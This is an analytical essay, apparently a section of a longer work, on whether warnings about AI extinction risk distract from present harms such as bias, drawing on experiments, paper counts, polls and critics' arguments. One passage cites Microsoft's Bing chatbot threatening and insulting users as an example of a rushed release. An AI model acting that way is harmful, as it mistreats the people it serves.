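The preamble's phrase "important and urgent" is enough to refute any claim that the Center for AI Safety denied or belittled present harms. However, hardly any critics made that claim explicitly.

Meyer came closest with "doesn't even go there", but that was a complaint about an omission. Torres's "mere ripples" was harsher but concerned the signatories' attitudes. Bender, Raji and Luccioni instead complained of distraction.

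Interviews support the charge of dismissal better than the statement does. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racism, quotes two interviews. Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance two days after the statement appeared. He said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told Rolling Stone that being replaced by a smarter digital intelligence was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Hinton was ranking two dangers, and people can rank bias second without belittling it. Tegmark's remark does sound dismissive, though it is also trivially true, because no issue can matter to people who no longer exist.

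The charge of distraction is about effects, so neither the preamble nor Hendrycks's "yes/and" can settle it. Testing the charge requires evidence about attention, money and laws.

### Do extinction headlines make people care less about bias?

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the content would differ between groups but the tone would not.

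Participants then rated AI's capability of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study included all three ratings. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third studies. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and by convention researchers treat a change as more than chance if its p-value is below 0.05.

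| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
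| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study was larger and found no such drop, so chance is the most likely explanation. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

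This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't change people's minds about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about whether such headlines divert attention. Distracted people usually stop thinking about a problem without deciding that it is unimportant. Hoes and Gilardi asked everyone to rate immediate harms, which brought those harms back to mind and may have undone any distraction. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than months of news. And no group read the existential headlines with an acknowledgement of other risks attached, so the experiments didn't test whether a preamble helps.

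Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post in favour of taking extinction seriously, went further, concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, gives the better reading because it treats the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

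### Money, laws and research

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of those institutional questions by reconstructing the distraction argument from articles and interviews as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who favour self-regulation, companies steering discussion toward the future, and politicians legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today.

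For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They argued against the fourth effect by pointing out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They judged the distraction argument "largely unsupported" but granted that some trade-offs exist. For instance, people worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias from training data, which might look useless to people worried about extinction.

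Swoboda and his colleagues drew much of their evidence that present harms were still getting attention from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald. President Biden's executive order on AI that year covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or risen, and funders were still supporting organizations that work on it. The British government's AI Safety Summit did emphasize existential risk, but Swoboda and his colleagues compared it to a climate summit, where delegates put global warming ahead of local air pollution because the meeting is international.

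This evidence makes a collapse of interest in present harms very unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a smaller loss. ChatGPT drew people to nearly every question about AI, so work on bias could have grown and still have grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. The evidence from California also predates SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that Newsom signed in 2025. Silva cites the law as a sign that governments have turned from harms to the public toward catastrophic risks. One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

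Concern about extinction has attracted money. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper critical of one main argument for existential risk, the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million to work on the problem. But nobody seems to have checked whether such money would otherwise have gone to research on bias, and a donor worried about extinction might well have given it to a cause unrelated to AI.

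Legislators' time is just as hard to track. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that job displacement and insecure income made up 53 percent of what members said about AI's threats to work. The study covers only debates about work, so extinction had little chance to crowd out other topics in its sample. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic concerns distract them from more immediate issues. The warning shows that some legislators were alert to the danger, but not how much distraction had occurred.

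The strongest case that institutions have been distracted comes from comparing the harms they discuss with the harms researchers have documented. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms in the research literature and the "mainly hypothetical issues" in some influential international governance initiatives. If the drafters of these initiatives left out documented harms because they were preoccupied with extinction, they were distracted in the critics' sense. But they may have had other reasons, such as a belief that existing laws already covered discrimination.

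Silva's figures on research are the most detailed of 2026. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The jump came between 2023 and 2024, soon after the statement. By 2025, safety papers were ahead of ethics papers, which made up 6.0 percent. The gap was wider at the seven conferences that aren't devoted to ethics, where safety papers made up 6.4 percent and ethics papers 4.2 percent.

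But the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent. And most of the new safety work wasn't about extinction. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about interpreting models' inner workings, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. Only 28 of 2,182 dealt with keeping control of AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. The study shows that safety research overtook ethics research, which may affect who sets the field's agenda, but it doesn't show that extinction research replaced ethics research.

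It did find that only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, which fits the critics' complaint better. Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, except Nvidia's and Cohere's, set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but not for discrimination, though companies may handle discrimination under other rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found a similar pattern on OpenAI's website, where "safety" came to include related concerns and "ethics" was never the organizing term. That is a change in one company's vocabulary, and the company could still give those concerns the same attention under a new name.

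Evidence about public discussion supports the critics less. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from 27 countries and found that existential risks were a small part of the coverage and that societal risks came first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction holds the public's attention less well than these issues do, though its effect on governments may be different.

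### Finite money and shared causes

Ryan Calo's argument in Undark does not depend on these measurements. He granted that people can in theory attend to both immediate and long-term concerns, but argued that because "money and attention are finite", putting speculative risks above concrete harms leaves less of both for those harms. He read the word "priority" in the signed sentence as an apparent concession of this point.

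The critic's objection to the word "priority" is fair, because calling something a priority means little if nothing else gets less attention or money. But the signatories asked for "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without specifying what should get less. It might be work on biased software or the money companies spend on making AI more capable. The preamble doesn't say what share of attention or money other AI risks should get.

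Calo also undercut the financial half of his argument. He predicted that mitigating extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories, "a pittance" compared with the cost of repairing the harm AI was already doing. If so, that work would leave plenty of money for present harms. His main worry seems to be that companies and governments, even with unlimited money, could use a cheap gesture as an excuse to avoid their obligation to pay for those repairs.

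Brauner and Chan, who volunteered to help construct the statement and collect signatures, called distraction the most common concern they had heard. They replied that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Their example was a health system's algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because institutions had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The other cause is competition with little accountability, which they illustrated with Microsoft's rushed release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users.

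The health example is a good one because the algorithm pursued a measurable goal that differed from the intended one, and people who fear extinction worry about the same mistake in a far more powerful system. The remedies overlap less, and Brauner and Chan admitted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Most of their proposals could serve both, including independent audits, public oversight of computing power and data, and human control over critical decisions. They also wanted companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on safety and AI's social effects, which would not take money from either camp.

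This common ground gives safety and ethics researchers a reason to cooperate, but most evidently haven't. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Audits, the most promising of the shared remedies, appeared in only 0.4 percent of Silva's safety papers and 4.9 percent of the ethics papers.

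Huw Price defended attention to extinction on different grounds. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), his reply to the *Nature* editorial, he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compared AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggested an upper limit closer to commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

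This is a strong reply to an editor who wants people to stop talking about extinction, but a weaker one to the charge of distraction, because a threshold for taking a risk seriously doesn't determine how to divide a budget between that risk and harms already under way. Price recognized that resources are finite, and saw this as a reason to study short-term and long-term risks together to avoid inefficient specialization. That is sensible where the same expertise applies to both, so his argument returns to the one about shared causes.

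### What the public objected to

A few days after the release, Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, polled 2,407 American adults about the statement. It estimated that 59 percent of the public agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Respondents probably didn't see the preamble, since the report describes showing them "the CAIS statement" and reproduces only the signed sentence. So most people could support the sentence without any assurance about other risks. Despite this support, about 68 percent worried at most a little about AI's negative effects in daily life, compared with 71 percent in April.

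Rethink Priorities surveyed another 1,101 people for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* and analysed the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36 percent of them, was that other priorities mattered more. The priorities they named were mostly climate change, war and pandemics, so their objection differed from the critics'. The preamble would have done little to satisfy them, because it acknowledges only other risks from AI.

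The preamble might have pleased some of the 23 percent of respondents who said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. A few of them also said they worried about other dangers, including governments using AI against their own people. The sample was small and not weighted to match the population, and the reasons people give for their opinions aren't always the real ones. Still, concern about biased or exploitative AI seems to have been a much bigger part of the published criticism than of the public's criticism.

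### Motives

In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Calo wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing," although he believed that most signatories were genuinely concerned. He suspected two motives: pointing to a hypothetical threat costs a company less than fixing its products, and, as Bender also suspected, the warning makes the technology look more powerful.

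Brauner and Chan answered that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who didn't work for industry, but that doesn't answer the criticism of the executives who signed. Swoboda and colleagues noted that tobacco and energy companies had usually played down the dangers of their products. An AI company that exaggerated the dangers of its own products would risk prompting the regulation it wanted to avoid, but it might take that risk if it expected to help write the rules.

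No wording of the preamble could have shown whether signatories wanted to distract the public from present harms. An executive with that aim would have signed just as willingly under a generous acknowledgement of those harms, since it committed him to nothing. Better evidence would be what his company lobbied against and whether it kept the staff who worked on those harms. Calo wrote that the market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff, but he didn't say which of those companies' leaders had signed.
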